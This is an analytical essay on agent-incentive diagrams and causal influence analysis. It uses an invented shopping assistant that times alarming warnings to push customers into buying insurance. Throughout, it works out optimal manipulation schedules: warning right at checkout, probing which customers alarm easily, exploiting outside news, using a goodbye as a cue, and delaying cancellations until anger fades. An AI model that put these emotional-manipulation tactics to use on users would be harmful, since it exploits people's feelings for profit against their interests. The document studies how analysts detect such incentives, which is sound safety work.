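Forming an opinion may also commit a person, even if she doesn't buy anything or turn down an offer. Andrade and Ariely describe an experiment by Ottati and Isbell (1996), who put people in a good or bad mood and then gave them information about a political candidate. A week later, the mood still affected how people judged him. Because the participants had known from the start that they would have to evaluate the candidate, Ottati and Isbell suspected that they had formed an impression on the spot and later relied on their memory of it.

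To test this idea, Pocheptsova and Novemsky (2008) induced a mood in people, showed them an object and asked some of them to evaluate it straight away. The mood affected later judgements and choices only among those who had evaluated the object at once. This finding suggests that if the shopping assistant sends its warning an hour early and the customer forms no opinion about insurance at the time, her alarm will have little lasting influence.

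Judgements of this kind might explain some longer-lasting effects outside the laboratory. In an experiment by Dutton and Aron, men met a female researcher on a frightening suspension bridge or a safe bridge. The men from the frightening bridge were more likely to phone her later, when their fear had presumably passed. Dutton and Aron thought that the men had mistaken their fear for attraction. Simonsohn found that the weather on the day of a campus visit influenced whether students enrolled several months later. He did not directly measure the visitors' moods, though, and it is speculation that the weather affected how pleasant they remembered the visit to be.

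### Two routes to a later choice

These findings make sense if an emotion can influence a later choice by two routes. The direct route depends on what the person feels when she chooses, so it weakens as the feeling fades. In the commitment route, the emotion sways an earlier choice or judgement, and she may act in line with it even after the feeling has gone.

This may help explain why Grimm and Mengel found a large effect of waiting and Oechssler and colleagues found a small one. Grimm and Mengel's delayed receivers had not already made a choice that could keep them acting on their anger, while everyone in Oechssler and colleagues' experiment had. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the length of the wait, so the comparison is only suggestive.

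Instead of warning a customer just before checkout, the shopping assistant could warn her earlier and follow up with a question. Suppose it sends the warning an hour before checkout and asks a minute later whether she would like her trip to be protected. In this invented example, 50% of the customers who saw the warning say yes, compared with 30% of those who didn't see it. By checkout the alarm has gone, but 80% of the customers who said yes buy insurance, compared with 20% of those who said no. The warning has therefore raised the share of customers who buy insurance from 38% to 50%.

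Timing still matters here, because the alarm has to be fresh when the assistant asks its question, though it can fade before the checkout. If the assistant asked half an hour after the warning, a brief alarm would no longer affect the answer, so no alarmed "yes" would carry over to the checkout.

The example assumes that a "yes" given in alarm lasts as long as one given calmly. Andrade and Ariely's explanation depends on people not noticing where their feelings came from, because people who do notice tend to correct for them. The students had little reason to connect a film clip with a bargaining game, but the customer knows the warning was about cancelled flights. If she remembers at checkout how much it frightened her, she may decide not to buy the insurance.

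## What does a static diagram get right, and what does it miss?

The four-node diagram of the shopping assistant is static, with one node per variable and no time index. It gets the most basic question right, because its path through the customer's arousal shows that the assistant might gain by influencing that arousal. But an analyst usually also wants to know whether the assistant will send alarming messages. To answer that, she has to add functions to the graph, and she can easily add the wrong ones if she ignores timing.

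### An example with assumed numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A warning raises the customer's arousal from 0 to 1, and the arousal then decays exponentially with a half-life of two minutes, slightly longer than Garcia and colleagues estimated for people reading forum threads. If her arousal at the checkout is $A$, she buys insurance with probability $0.20 + 0.30A$. A purchase adds 1 to the assistant's utility. Each warning subtracts 0.05 because it drives a few customers away, so the diagram needs an extra arrow from the message directly to the utility. The example leaves out the few seconds that arousal takes to rise, and the commitment route, in which a customer decides while alarmed and sticks to her decision.

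A warning sent $L$ minutes before the checkout raises the probability of a purchase by

$$g(L) = 0.30 \times 2^{-L/2}.$$

The gain is 0.30 if the warning comes at the checkout, 0.15 if it comes two minutes earlier and about 0.009 if it comes ten minutes earlier. Sending it is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the cost of 0.05. This requires $2^{L/2} < 6$, so the lag $L$ must be below $2\log_2 6$, or about 5.2 minutes. The assistant gains most by sending the warning at the checkout, where it nets 0.25 per customer.

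Now suppose an analyst fits a static model to data from hour-long sessions that all end at the checkout. In half of them the assistant sent one warning at a random moment, and in the other half it sent none. She records whether there was a warning and whether the customer bought insurance, but not when the warning came. Her arousal node stands for the customer's peak arousal during the session, which is 1 with a warning and 0 without. The average gain from a warning is

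$$\frac{1}{60}\int_0^{60} 0.30 \times 2^{-L/2}\,dL \;\approx\; 0.014.$$

In her data, about 21.4% of warned customers buy insurance, compared with 20% of the others. This difference of 0.014 is less than 0.05, so the optimal policy in her model is never to send a warning. An assistant that could choose when to warn customers would instead warn every one of them at the checkout.

The analyst calculated the average correctly, but it mixes a few very effective warnings with many useless ones. The roughly 9% of warnings that fall in the last 5.2 minutes produce five sixths of the total gain.

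### Why the fitted function fails

The structural functions should stay the same whichever policy the system follows. The analyst's diagram leaves out the lag, so the lag becomes part of the randomness in how customers respond. That is harmless as long as the assistant sends its warnings at random. Once it chooses when to send them, the lag depends on its policy, and the effect of a warning on purchases can rise from 0.014 to 0.30. The analyst's function describes the random schedule, which the assistant has an incentive to abandon.

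The analyst could also make the opposite error. If all the warnings in the data had come at the checkout, she would have estimated a gain of 0.30. With no lag in her model, she would then predict a gain from a warning at any time, including at the start of the hour, when it would lose the full 0.05.

The length of the sessions can also change the static model's prediction. If sessions lasted less than about 17 minutes, with the customers' alarm and the commission unchanged, the average gain from a randomly timed warning would exceed 0.05, and the model would predict that the assistant sends warnings.

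How much this matters depends on how long the emotion lasts. The table repeats the calculation for other half-lives, with hour-long sessions and all other assumptions unchanged. Fan and colleagues found the five-minute figure for negative feeling on Twitter and the eleven-minute figure for positive feeling. The one-hour figure represents an emotion that fades more slowly.

| Half-life | Longest lag at which a warning pays | Average gain over the hour | Prediction of the static model |
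|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 0.014 | no warning |
| 5 minutes | 12.9 minutes | 0.036 | no warning |
| 11 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 0.078 | warning |
| 60 minutes | the whole session | 0.216 | warning |

The static model's prediction changes at a half-life of about seven minutes. At eleven minutes, it correctly predicts that a warning can be worthwhile but greatly underestimates the benefit. It predicts a net benefit of about 0.03, while a warning at the checkout would bring 0.25. At a half-life of an hour, its estimate is much closer. An analyst probably doesn't need a time index to study sadness, but does need one to study brief alarm.

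### The incentive is present in both models

The path criterion has not failed here. The incentive is present if changing only the customer's arousal, to the level a different decision would cause, changes the utility. In the static model, the optimal policy is silence, which gives a utility of 0.20. If the assistant stayed silent, and so avoided the penalty for sending a warning, but the customer had the arousal a warning would have caused, the utility would be 0.214. The incentive is therefore present, because the two utilities differ.

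In a model that specifies that the warning comes at the checkout, the optimal policy is to send it, which yields 0.45. If the customer stayed calm but the penalty still applied, the yield would be 0.15. The incentive is present in both models because the yields differ in both, and only the size of the difference has changed, from 0.014 to 0.30.

The definition does not depend on this size. A warning sent a full hour early raises the probability of a purchase by about three in ten billion, and even that counts as an incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) note in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that their definition amounts to requiring a nonzero natural indirect effect. This standard quantity in causal inference is the part of one variable's effect on another that passes through a third. Here it is the part of the warning's effect on utility that passes through arousal. Its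 size could be used to measure the strength of an incentive.

Measuring the size would be hard. Carey points out that quantities of this kind combine two situations that can't both happen. An experimenter would need a customer who has the warning on her screen but is exactly as calm as she would have been without it. Although one line of arithmetic is enough when the functions are invented, measuring the size with real customers requires extra assumptions, such as that the warning doesn't affect what they buy in any other way.

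Carey also defines a stricter concept, subtractive intent, for which the two models give different results. A system that chooses one policy over a worse one has subtractive intent to influence a variable if the chosen policy would lose its whole advantage once the variable behaved as it would under the worse policy. At the checkout, a warning that left the customer calm would yield 0.15, less than the 0.20 from silence, so an assistant that sends a warning intends to influence her arousal. In the static model, the assistant prefers silence. Even if the customer were as aroused as she would be after a warning, silence would yield 0.214, more than the 0.164 from sending one, so the assistant has no such intent.

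Carey assesses intent using a model of what the system itself believes, so the static prediction might be right in some cases. An assistant that had learned only from session averages, with no record of when it gave its warnings, might conclude that warnings don't increase insurance sales and stay silent. The static model is wrong about an assistant that can give warnings at different moments and learn when they sell insurance.

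### What else disappears when an hour becomes one node

A static diagram doesn't show which message matters. Suppose the assistant sends six warnings, one every ten minutes, with the last at the checkout, and each one raises arousal back to 1. Together they raise the probability of a purchase by 0.30 and carry a total penalty of 0.30, so the assistant gains nothing. The last warning alone would have raised the probability by the same amount, with a penalty of only 0.05. If the diagram's only options are all six warnings or none, the analyst will conclude that the assistant has no reason to prefer either.

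Carey extends the path criterion to systems that make several decisions. The analyst takes one decision at a time and treats all the others as chance events. If no path leads from that decision through the variable to the utility, the system has no incentive to use that decision to influence the variable, whatever it does at the others. This is useful for ruling out incentives, but it can't rule one out for any of the six warnings here, because a path runs from each of them through arousal to the purchase.

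Whether an incentive is really present at one decision can depend on the other decisions. Carey's example is a lock with two dials that opens only at 9 and 9. There is an incentive to set the second dial to 9 only if the first is at 9, because otherwise the lock stays shut. Similarly, the last of the six warnings, at the checkout, will raise arousal to 1 regardless of the first five, so those five make no difference. If the assistant could not send the last warning, it would have a small incentive to send the one before it.

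A static diagram also can't represent an assistant that watches how the customer reacts before it sends its next message. An information link from arousal back to the message would create a cycle, which these diagrams don't allow. For the same reason, the definition of the value of information in *Agent Incentives* applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect. So if a diagram has a single arousal node downstream of the message, an analyst can't ask what the assistant would gain by observing the customer's arousal first.

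The recommender diagram in *Agent Incentives* avoids this problem by using separate nodes for the user's opinions before and after the posts, so that the system can observe a model of the earlier ones. The two nodes already bring a little time into the diagram, and the approach works because a user's politics before a session are a good guide to her politics during it. But if her arousal has a half-life of two minutes, a reading taken an hour before the checkout is useless. The system would need one from the last few minutes, which the assistant's earlier messages may already have affected.

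### How the flag itself can go missing

Poor timing can also lead an analyst to get the graph wrong, not just the functions. Suppose she measures arousal with a questionnaire ten minutes after the checkout. By then, the arousal from a warning there has fallen from 1 to about 0.03, which a questionnaire is unlikely to detect. She might conclude that the warnings alarm nobody and delete the arrow from the message to arousal. No path through arousal would remain, so the criterion would rule out an incentive that exists.

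Averaging arousal over the session can mislead the analyst even more. A warning ten minutes before the checkout raises the customer's average arousal for the hour by about 0.05, because nearly all of the alarm occurs during the session. A warning right at the checkout adds nothing to that average, because the session ends immediately afterwards. Yet the late warning raises the probability of a purchase by 0.30, and the early one by less than 0.01. Among warned customers, those with higher average arousal would therefore buy less insurance, and the analyst might infer that alarm makes people less likely to buy it.

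Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for it, because an incentive on the proxy may lead to the same decisions. This warning applies to both mistakes. An assistant may have no incentive to influence the questionnaire reading or the hourly average but still have a strong incentive to influence how alarmed the customer is when she clicks.

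Leaving out an arrow to avoid a loop can cause a similar error. Suppose alarm has no effect on purchases, but the assistant sends an early warning to find out which customers alarm easily, then offers everyone else a discount. Arousal now affects utility only through the assistant's next message. A static diagram has to omit the arrow from arousal back to the message, so the analyst would find no incentive to provoke alarm, even though the assistant profits from doing so.

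The flag can also depend on which part of the system the analyst treats as the agent. Carey shows this with a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst treats the whole program as an agent pursuing reward, it can have an incentive to influence its future surroundings. If she treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, there is no such incentive and any influence on those surroundings is a side effect, even though the program is the same. The shopping assistant might likewise pick whichever message has the highest predicted sales. If that prediction is the utility, no arrow runs from the customer's alarm to the utility, even if the predictions are high because alarmed customers bought insurance in the past.

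### How far the authors' caveats answer the objection

*Agent Incentives* says that the graphical results do not help with subtler questions such as the relative strength of different incentives, and that causal diagrams "struggle to express dynamically changing causal relationships". Carey adds that establishing the strength of an incentive requires detailed knowledge of how strongly the variables affect one another. He also says that some situations don't fit any fixed graph and are better described by a probability tree, which branches at each event and can have different causal relations on different branches.

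Whether a static diagram suits fading emotions depends on how they fade. Under exponential decay, the effect of a warning shrinks but never reaches zero, so the arrow from the warning to arousal at the checkout is always correct, even if the effect is tiny after an hour. If an emotion instead stops abruptly, as in Lange's simulations with strongly connected components, a warning has an effect at some lags and none at others. A single graph can then be right only in the sense that an effect exists at some lag.

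Nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows one. Carey suggests that a proof might resemble an existing result in statistics, which says that variables connected in a graph are almost always statistically dependent. If so, the path criterion would nearly always be right when it flags a variable, but even an incentive worth three in ten billion would count as a correct flag. An operator deciding what to worry about would then get nearly all the useful information from the strength of the incentive.

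As a defence of the criterion, these caveats seem to me sufficient.

The worked example doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about which incentives a graph allows. The analyst's mistake was in her functions, which the theorem doesn't supply.

She could even have avoided the mistake with a static diagram. If her decision node had offered a choice of when to send the warning, and her arousal node had stood for arousal at the checkout, the same four nodes would have given the right answer, which is to send the warning at the last moment. But she would have had to treat the whole schedule as one decision, so she still couldn't have represented an assistant that adjusts its next message to the customer's reaction.

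The caveats are less convincing as a defence of how people use the method. *Agent Incentives* presents the diagrams as a way to "understand and predict the behaviour" of trained systems, and Everitt and colleagues likewise introduce incentives as a way to predict behaviour without fully understanding a system's internal workings. Carey and colleagues are more careful, writing that incentive analysis predicts behaviour "(imperfectly)", assuming the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. But a smart assistant weighs what it would gain from a warning against what it would lose, and a prediction of its behaviour has to include that comparison.

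A static diagram suits a social media feed better than a checkout, where the outcome depends on one click. The recommender that Carey and colleagues analyse maximises clicks over a time window in which the user repeatedly decides whether to click. Suppose she makes such a decision every two minutes, and arousal affects each one as it affects the insurance purchase. A provocation would then bring between 0.30 and 0.60 extra clicks in total, almost regardless of when it came, because another decision is never more than two minutes away. Timing would matter much only near the end of the window.

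For the checkout, the danger is that someone takes the flag seriously, tests it with randomly timed warnings, finds an increase of 1.4 percentage points and decides that no safeguard is needed. Carey acknowledges that behaviour may depend on exactly how one variable responds to another, and recommends starting from a particular safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help. Here that would mean keeping the time of each warning. In the analyst's data, about one in twelve warned customers received the warning in the last five minutes, and about 34% of them bought insurance, compared with 20% of customers who received no warning.

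## How does an unrolled diagram represent decay and decision points?

An unrolled diagram shows when each warning occurs by giving every variable a separate node for each minute. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use such diagrams to work out when a system would gain by interfering with the process that rewards it. They mention Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. However, none of their diagrams has a node for emotion, and a diagram of the shopping assistant needs one for every minute.

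### Building the diagram

Everitt and colleagues start with the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts over many steps. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and acts, and the state and action determine the next state. Unrolling this model gives one state node, one action node and one reward node per step. They draw only three steps, which is enough to show the pattern. In a variant, the agent sees only an observation of the state, so it may base its action on everything it has observed and done so far.

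For the shopping assistant, arousal takes the place of the state, and the message takes the place of the action. Suppose the session lasts 60 minutes and the customer reaches the checkout in minute 60. At the start of each minute, the assistant observes something like her scrolling speed, which gives a rough idea of her arousal in the previous minute. It then decides whether to send a warning. Her arousal in that minute depends on the message and on her arousal in the minute before. The last three minutes look like this:

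```
[ Message 58 ]   ( Obs 59 ) --> [ Message 59 ]   ( Obs 60 ) --> [ Message 60 ]
      |          ^                    |          ^                    |
      v        /                      v        /                      v
( Arousal 58 ) ---------------> ( Arousal 59 ) ---------------> ( Arousal 60 ) --> ( Choice ) --> < Utility >
```

The drawing leaves out the penalty for each warning, which needs an arrow from each message to its own utility node. It also leaves out the links for the assistant's memory of earlier minutes. In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, an action changes only the next state, but here a message takes effect in the minute it is sent, so a warning at the checkout has a lag of zero.

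The customer chooses only in minute 60, so the diagram has a single choice node. An assistant that reacts to the customer no longer creates a cycle, because the arrows from arousal to observation to message always lead forward in time.

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. Exponential decay meets this condition because the share of the emotion lost each minute doesn't depend on how old the emotion is. If the emotion instead stops abruptly, as in some of Lange's simulations, two customers could be equally alarmed although one will calm down in a minute and the other in ten. The analyst would then have to add the time since the last warning to the state. If each warning frightened the customer less than the one before, the analyst would also have to add the number of warnings so far.

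### Why unrolling is not enough

The path criterion still doesn't detect timing. A path runs from the message in minute 1 through the arousal nodes for minutes 1 to 60 to the choice and the utility. The criterion therefore flags all 60 arousal nodes, just as *MONA* flags every later state for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

Timing appears once the functions include decay. In the base example, a warning raises arousal to 1, and arousal has a half-life of two minutes. With $M_t = 1$ for a warning in minute $t$ and $M_t = 0$ for silence, arousal is

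$$A_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M_t = 1,\\ c\,A_{t-1} & \text{if } M_t = 0,\end{cases} \qquad c = 2^{-1/2} \approx 0.71.$$

The number $c$ is the carry-over for a one-minute step. If $c$ were 1, the customer's alarm would never fade, and if it were 0.01, almost none of it would remain after a minute. The graph would be the same in both cases.

The analyst can also represent timing by changing the graph's arrows. She has to remove the whole chain of arrows between arousal nodes and draw arrows from each message to arousal in its own minute and the following five. Deleting just one arrow from the chain would block every earlier warning, including one sent a moment before. If the assistant observes nothing about the customer, only the messages in minutes 55 to 60 then have a path through arousal to the choice. The criterion therefore rules out an incentive to use any of the other 54 messages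 to alarm the customer.

If the assistant does observe the customer, her early arousal can still affect the utility by influencing what the assistant sends later. Everitt and colleagues discuss this kind of structure, in which every path from a variable to the utility passes through the agent's own later actions. The agent's only reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative about something else. An early warning might then help the assistant learn how easily the customer becomes alarmed, but the alarm itself would not last until the checkout.

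A cut-off of five minutes is reasonable because a warning five minutes before the checkout raises the probability of a purchase by 0.053, just above its cost of 0.05, while one sent six minutes before raises it by only 0.038. But the cut-off can hide the combined effect of earlier warnings. If each warning added to the customer's arousal instead of resetting it to 1, warnings in all of the first 54 minutes would together raise the probability of a purchase by about 0.13. At 0.05 each, their total cost would far exceed that gain, but an assistant that could alarm people at no cost, perhaps through its tone, would have an incentive that the diagram leaves out.

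### The size of the incentive in each minute

Everitt and colleagues leave open how to quantify an agent's degree of influence, but a simple measure is enough for this example. For each minute $t$, the analyst compares the expected utility when arousal in that minute is what a warning would make it with the expected utility when it is what silence would make it. She leaves out the penalty and assumes that the assistant is silent in every other minute. The difference is

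$$G_t = 0.30 \times 2^{-(60-t)/2}.$$

The chart shows this difference for the last eleven minutes of the session.

```
Minute   Size of the incentive (one # is about 0.01)
  50     #                                0.009
  51     #                                0.013
  52     ##                               0.019
  53     ###                              0.027
  54     ####                             0.038
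  55     #####                            0.053
  56     ########                         0.075
  57     ###########                      0.106
  58     ###############                  0.150
  59     #####################            0.212
  60     ##############################   0.300
```

Only the last six bars exceed the cost of a warning. At minute 30, the size is only about 0.00001.

The analyst should not add these numbers up or count a single warning's effect at every arousal node it passes through. The whole effect of a warning in minute 50 passes through arousal in minute 50, then arousal in minute 51, and so on. Counting it at every node would inflate 0.009 to about 0.10.

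### Sixty decisions instead of one

The assistant now makes 60 decisions, so the analyst must either treat the whole schedule as one decision or assume something about the later messages.

If the assistant can send a warning or stay silent in each minute, there are $2^{60}$ schedules, more than a quintillion, even if it never reacts to the customer. The best schedule is to stay silent for 59 minutes and send a warning at the checkout, which yields a utility of 0.45. Suppose the customer's arousal in minute 55 were what it would have been after a warning in that minute. The warning at the checkout would still raise her arousal to 1, so the utility would remain 0.45. The same holds for every minute before the checkout. When the analyst treats the schedule as a single decision, there is therefore an incentive only on arousal in minute 60, although the graph flags all 60 arousal nodes. Formally,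 this incentive belongs to the whole schedule rather than to the last message.

With the other approach, the result depends on what the analyst assumes about later messages. If the assistant sends nothing after minute 55, a warning in that minute gains 0.053 and loses 0.05, so it is barely worthwhile. If the assistant will send a warning at the checkout anyway, the earlier warning gains nothing and still loses 0.05.

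The natural solution is to work backwards from the last decision. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) illustrates this with a consumer who decides how much to spend in each of two periods. Her savings are the only link between the periods, so an analyst can first work out what each amount of savings would be worth in the second period, then use those values to find the best spending in the first.

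Arousal links the minutes in the same way. At the checkout, another warning is worthwhile unless the customer's arousal would otherwise be above five sixths. Even if the assistant had warned her a minute earlier, her arousal would have fallen to 0.71, so the assistant would gain 0.088 from a new warning, more than it loses by sending it. The assistant will send a warning at the checkout whatever it did before, so it gains nothing from earlier ones.

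Assumptions about later decisions can also change which incentives the graph allows. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent in a small grid world whose reward function mistakenly favours collecting rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user will correct the reward function to favour diamonds. An agent that anticipates how this correction would change its later actions has a reason to avoid the user. In the same environment, an agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions has no such reason, so it doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

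Benthall and Lujan also propose a more general model for problems that unfold over time, the structural causal decision process. This causal model repeats from step to step and includes a variable for how much future rewards count. It can represent how an agent forms memories, whereas the usual models of partial observation assume that the agent updates its beliefs rationally. This could help an analyst describe an assistant that keeps only a short summary of the conversation. However, the paper is about building, combining and solving models, so the analyst would still have to calculate the size of each incentive.

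### What an observation is worth

For problems with several decisions, researchers have made more progress on the value of information. This is the gain in attainable utility from observing a variable before deciding. An analyst can use the unrolled diagram, but not the static one, to ask what the assistant would gain by observing arousal, because a message in minute 60 does not affect arousal in minute 59.

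van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, study a test that Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed in 2000. The analyst looks for an information link that tells the system nothing new about any utility that the decision can affect, given what else the system observes. She removes the link and looks again, because removing one link can make another useless. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that every link removed in this way has no value, whatever the functions are. Van Merwijk and his co-authors proved the other half. If a link from a chance node survives, at least one model with the same graph gives it a positive value.

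The proof applies only to soluble diagrams. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the system can always find the best rule for the next decision without knowing which rules it followed for earlier ones. An assistant that remembers all its earlier messages and observations meets this condition.

Suppose instead that the assistant has no memory and only a rough reading of the customer's arousal. How much a warning in minute 60 would add depends on whether the assistant already sent one in minute 59, so it would have to know the rule it followed then, and the diagram is not soluble. With an exact reading of her arousal, the diagram would be soluble even without memory, because earlier minutes affect the purchase only through her current arousal.

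The theorem doesn't cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. Van Merwijk and colleagues give a simple case in which the test keeps a link from an earlier decision to a later one even though the link has no value. The system can fix the best pair of decisions in advance, so it doesn't need to check what it did. Similarly, an assistant that follows a fixed schedule of warnings doesn't need a record of the warnings it has given.

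*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) shows that remembering a decision can be valuable in a diagram that isn't soluble. In its example, the first decision-maker sees the result of a coin toss. The second sees only what the first one did and earns 1 for naming the result. If the first copies the coin and the second copies the first, they always succeed, but if the second sees nothing, their expected reward is at most 0.5. An assistant that kept its own messages but lost the customer's replies could likewise use its messages as notes.

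In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim proposed a more powerful test for showing that an observation has no value in diagrams that are not soluble. Carey and colleagues prove that one of the test's conditions is necessary. If that condition fails for every observation in a graph, and each decision and observation also passes some simpler checks, then any of the observations can be valuable in some model. They leave open whether the test as a whole detects every worthless observation that can be identified from the graph alone.

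Intentional manipulation can also depend on the value of information. If the customer's early alarm can affect her purchase only through the assistant's later messages, the assistant can intentionally manipulate her alarm to influence the purchase only if the observations that lead to those messages are valuable to it.

Suppose the warning raises arousal to 1 in half the customers and has no effect on the others. Everitt and colleagues represent such unknown facts about the environment with a hidden node, which the agent can learn about from its earlier observations. If the assistant didn't know who was susceptible, it would do best to warn everyone at the checkout, which gains 0.15 on average and nets 0.10. If it knew, it could warn only the susceptible customers and net 0.125 on average. Knowing who is susceptible therefore adds 0.025 per checkout.

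To learn whether the customer is susceptible, the assistant could send an early warning and watch her reaction. With a penalty of 0.05, this test would not be worthwhile for a single purchase, but it would be if she came back and the assistant could use the result at three or more checkouts. Her alarm at the early warning would be gone by then, but the assistant would still know that she was susceptible.

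### A sign that the choice is near

So far, the assistant has known that the customer will reach the checkout in minute 60. If she is instead equally likely to reach it at any moment of the hour, the analyst adds a node for the time of the choice and draws an arrow from it to the choice. The choice also needs an arrow from every arousal node, since any of them might affect it.

A blind assistant has to fix its schedule in advance and can't observe whether the customer has already chosen. A warning early in the hour gains 0.014 on average, because most choices come long after the alarm has faded. Later warnings gain even less, because the customer may already have chosen. Each warning carries a penalty of 0.05, so the assistant does best to stay silent.

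Suppose the customer always opens her basket just before the checkout, and the assistant can observe this. It can wait for this sign before sending its warning, which nets 0.25. Without the sign it would net nothing, so the value of information is 0.25. A goodbye to a chatbot can serve as the same kind of sign. A user who writes that she has to go is about to choose whether to leave, and the chatbot's reply reaches her before she decides.

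The path criterion flags the same arousal nodes with or without the sign, even though the sign turns an assistant that never warns anyone into one that warns every customer. The test for value of information detects this difference. It keeps the links from the sign to the messages because the sign carries information about when the customer will choose.

Even without a sign, the assistant might notice that the customer hasn't reached the checkout. As the hour runs out, her choice must be close, so a warning eventually becomes worthwhile. The best plan starts about twelve minutes before the end of the hour and sends up to five warnings, stopping as soon as she chooses. But it gains an average of only about 0.015 per session, because most customers have chosen before it starts. The basket sign would still be worth about 0.235 to this assistant.

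The sign also doesn't have to be very reliable. If false signs come long before the real choice, a warning sent at a false sign gains almost nothing. A warning at a true sign gains 0.30, so responding to the sign is worthwhile as long as more than one sign in six is true. The benefit falls in proportion to the share of choices that come without a sign. If only half of all customers opened their baskets before choosing, and nobody opened one at any other time, the assistant's net gain would be 0.125 per customer.

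### An earlier choice that affects the final one

In all these examples, the customer's alarm affects her final choice only if it lasts until then. But alarm that fades sooner can still affect that choice if it first influences a smaller commitment, as Andrade and Ariely's experiment suggests can happen with anger. Suppose the customer reaches the final checkout in minute 60, but in minute 30 the assistant asks whether she wants her trip protected. She says yes with probability $0.20 + 0.30A_{30}$, and saying yes raises the probability that she later buys insurance by 0.20.

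The diagram needs a new node for this answer, with an arrow from arousal in minute 30 and an arrow to the final choice. With $E = 1$ for yes and $E = 0$ for no, the probability of a purchase is

$$P(\text{buys}) = 0.20 + 0.30A_{60} + 0.20E.$$

A warning in minute 30 raises the probability of an early yes by 0.30, and therefore the probability of a purchase by $0.30 \times 0.20 = 0.06$. This increase is slightly more than the warning's cost. By minute 60, only about 0.003% of the alarm remains.

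| Warnings | Probability of a purchase | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Minute 30 only | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Minute 60 only | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Minutes 30 and 60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The best schedule now has two warnings, one early and one at the checkout. The checkout warning no longer makes the early one useless, because the early one works by influencing the customer's answer.

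A chart of the incentive by minute would therefore have a small peak at minute 30 and a large one at minute 60. The small peak is narrow. A warning in minute 29 would gain only 0.042, less than the assistant would lose by giving it, because the alarm would already have faded a little when the assistant asked its question. Even a warning in minute 30 would lose more than it gained if saying yes to that question raised the probability of a later purchase by less than about 0.17.

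In such cases, an analyst who removes the effects of old messages needs to include the early answer in her diagram. With a five-minute cut-off for arousal and no node for that answer, the diagram has no path from the message in minute 30 to the purchase. Adding the node restores the path without changing the cut-off.

### When the assistant decides when to ask

The assistant may also be able to open the insurance offer at any time, which makes the time of the customer's choice depend on the assistant's own decision. It can then send a warning and make the offer in the same minute. This nets 0.25 without any sign from the customer, so the basket sign, which was worth 0.25 when she chose the time, is now worth nothing.

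Such an assistant can also exploit an emotion it didn't provoke. Suppose it can't send warnings, but it can observe that news of an airline strike has raised the customer's arousal to 0.5. If it makes its offer immediately, the probability of a purchase is 0.35, compared with 0.20 if it waits until she is calm. The assistant has no instrumental control incentive on her arousal, because it can't influence it. *Agent Incentives* defines a separate concept for this case, the response incentive, which is present on a variable when every optimal policy responds to that variable. An analyst who looks only for control incentives would miss this case.

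If warnings were available, the assistant would send this customer one too, because raising her arousal from 0.5 to 1 would gain it another 0.15, while sending the warning would lose it 0.05. It would do better to make the offer without a warning only if the news had already raised her arousal above five sixths.

Control over timing also lets the assistant use the early commitment with one warning instead of two. It can send the warning, ask whether she would like her trip protected and make the final offer, all within a minute, so the same alarm influences both answers. The probability of a purchase is 0.60, as with two warnings half an hour apart, but the assistant's utility is 0.55 instead of 0.50 because it sends only one warning.

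In other cases, the assistant would gain by making the customer wait, just as the proposers in Grimm and Mengel's ultimatum game would have gained from a delay. Suppose a subscription service uses an assistant to handle cancellations, and a customer's anger adds $0.30A$ to the probability that she cancels. If her arousal $A$ starts at 1 and has a half-life of two minutes, asking her to confirm immediately adds 0.30 to that probability. Four minutes of identity checks before the question would reduce the addition to 0.075, without the assistant having to send her any emotional messages.

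## How finely must time be divided, and is there an alternative to unrolling?

Adding a time index to the shopping assistant's diagram helps only if the steps are short enough. One-minute steps suit alarm with a half-life of two minutes. If the diagram were unrolled into three twenty-minute steps instead, an analyst could again conclude that warnings aren't worth sending.

### When a step is too long

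With a half-life of two minutes, the carry-over (the share of arousal left after one step) is 0.84 for a 30-second step but only 0.001 for a twenty-minute step. With twenty-minute steps, only a warning in the last step noticeably affects the purchase, and the diagram doesn't show whether that warning came one minute or nineteen minutes before the checkout.

Suppose, as before, that the analyst learns the effect of a warning from sessions in which it came at a random moment. If a step lasts $\Delta$ minutes, the average gain from a warning in the last step is

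$$\bar g(\Delta) = \frac{1}{\Delta}\int_0^{\Delta} 0.30 \times 2^{-L/2}\,dL \;\approx\; \frac{0.87}{\Delta}\left(1 - 2^{-\Delta/2}\right).$$

The table gives this average for an hour-long session. It counts one node per step for the observation, one for the message and one for arousal. The last column assumes data on 1,000 warned customers.

| Length of step | Carry-over | Average gain in the last step | Nodes | Warned customers per step |
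|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.84 | 0.275 | 360 | 8 |
| 1 minute | 0.71 | 0.254 | 180 | 17 |
| 2 minutes | 0.50 | 0.216 | 90 | 33 |
| 5 minutes | 0.18 | 0.143 | 36 | 83 |
| 20 minutes | 0.001 | 0.043 | 9 | 333 |

A warning carries a penalty of 0.05, so a model with twenty-minute steps predicts that the assistant stays silent. A model with five-minute steps shows the incentive but only about half of the 0.30 that a warning at the checkout would gain.

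The one-minute diagram avoided averaging by treating any warning in minute 60 as if it came at checkout. This exaggerates the gain only slightly when a step lasts a minute. With twenty-minute steps, the same assumption would give a warning sent nineteen minutes before checkout a gain of 0.30, when its real gain is about 0.0004.

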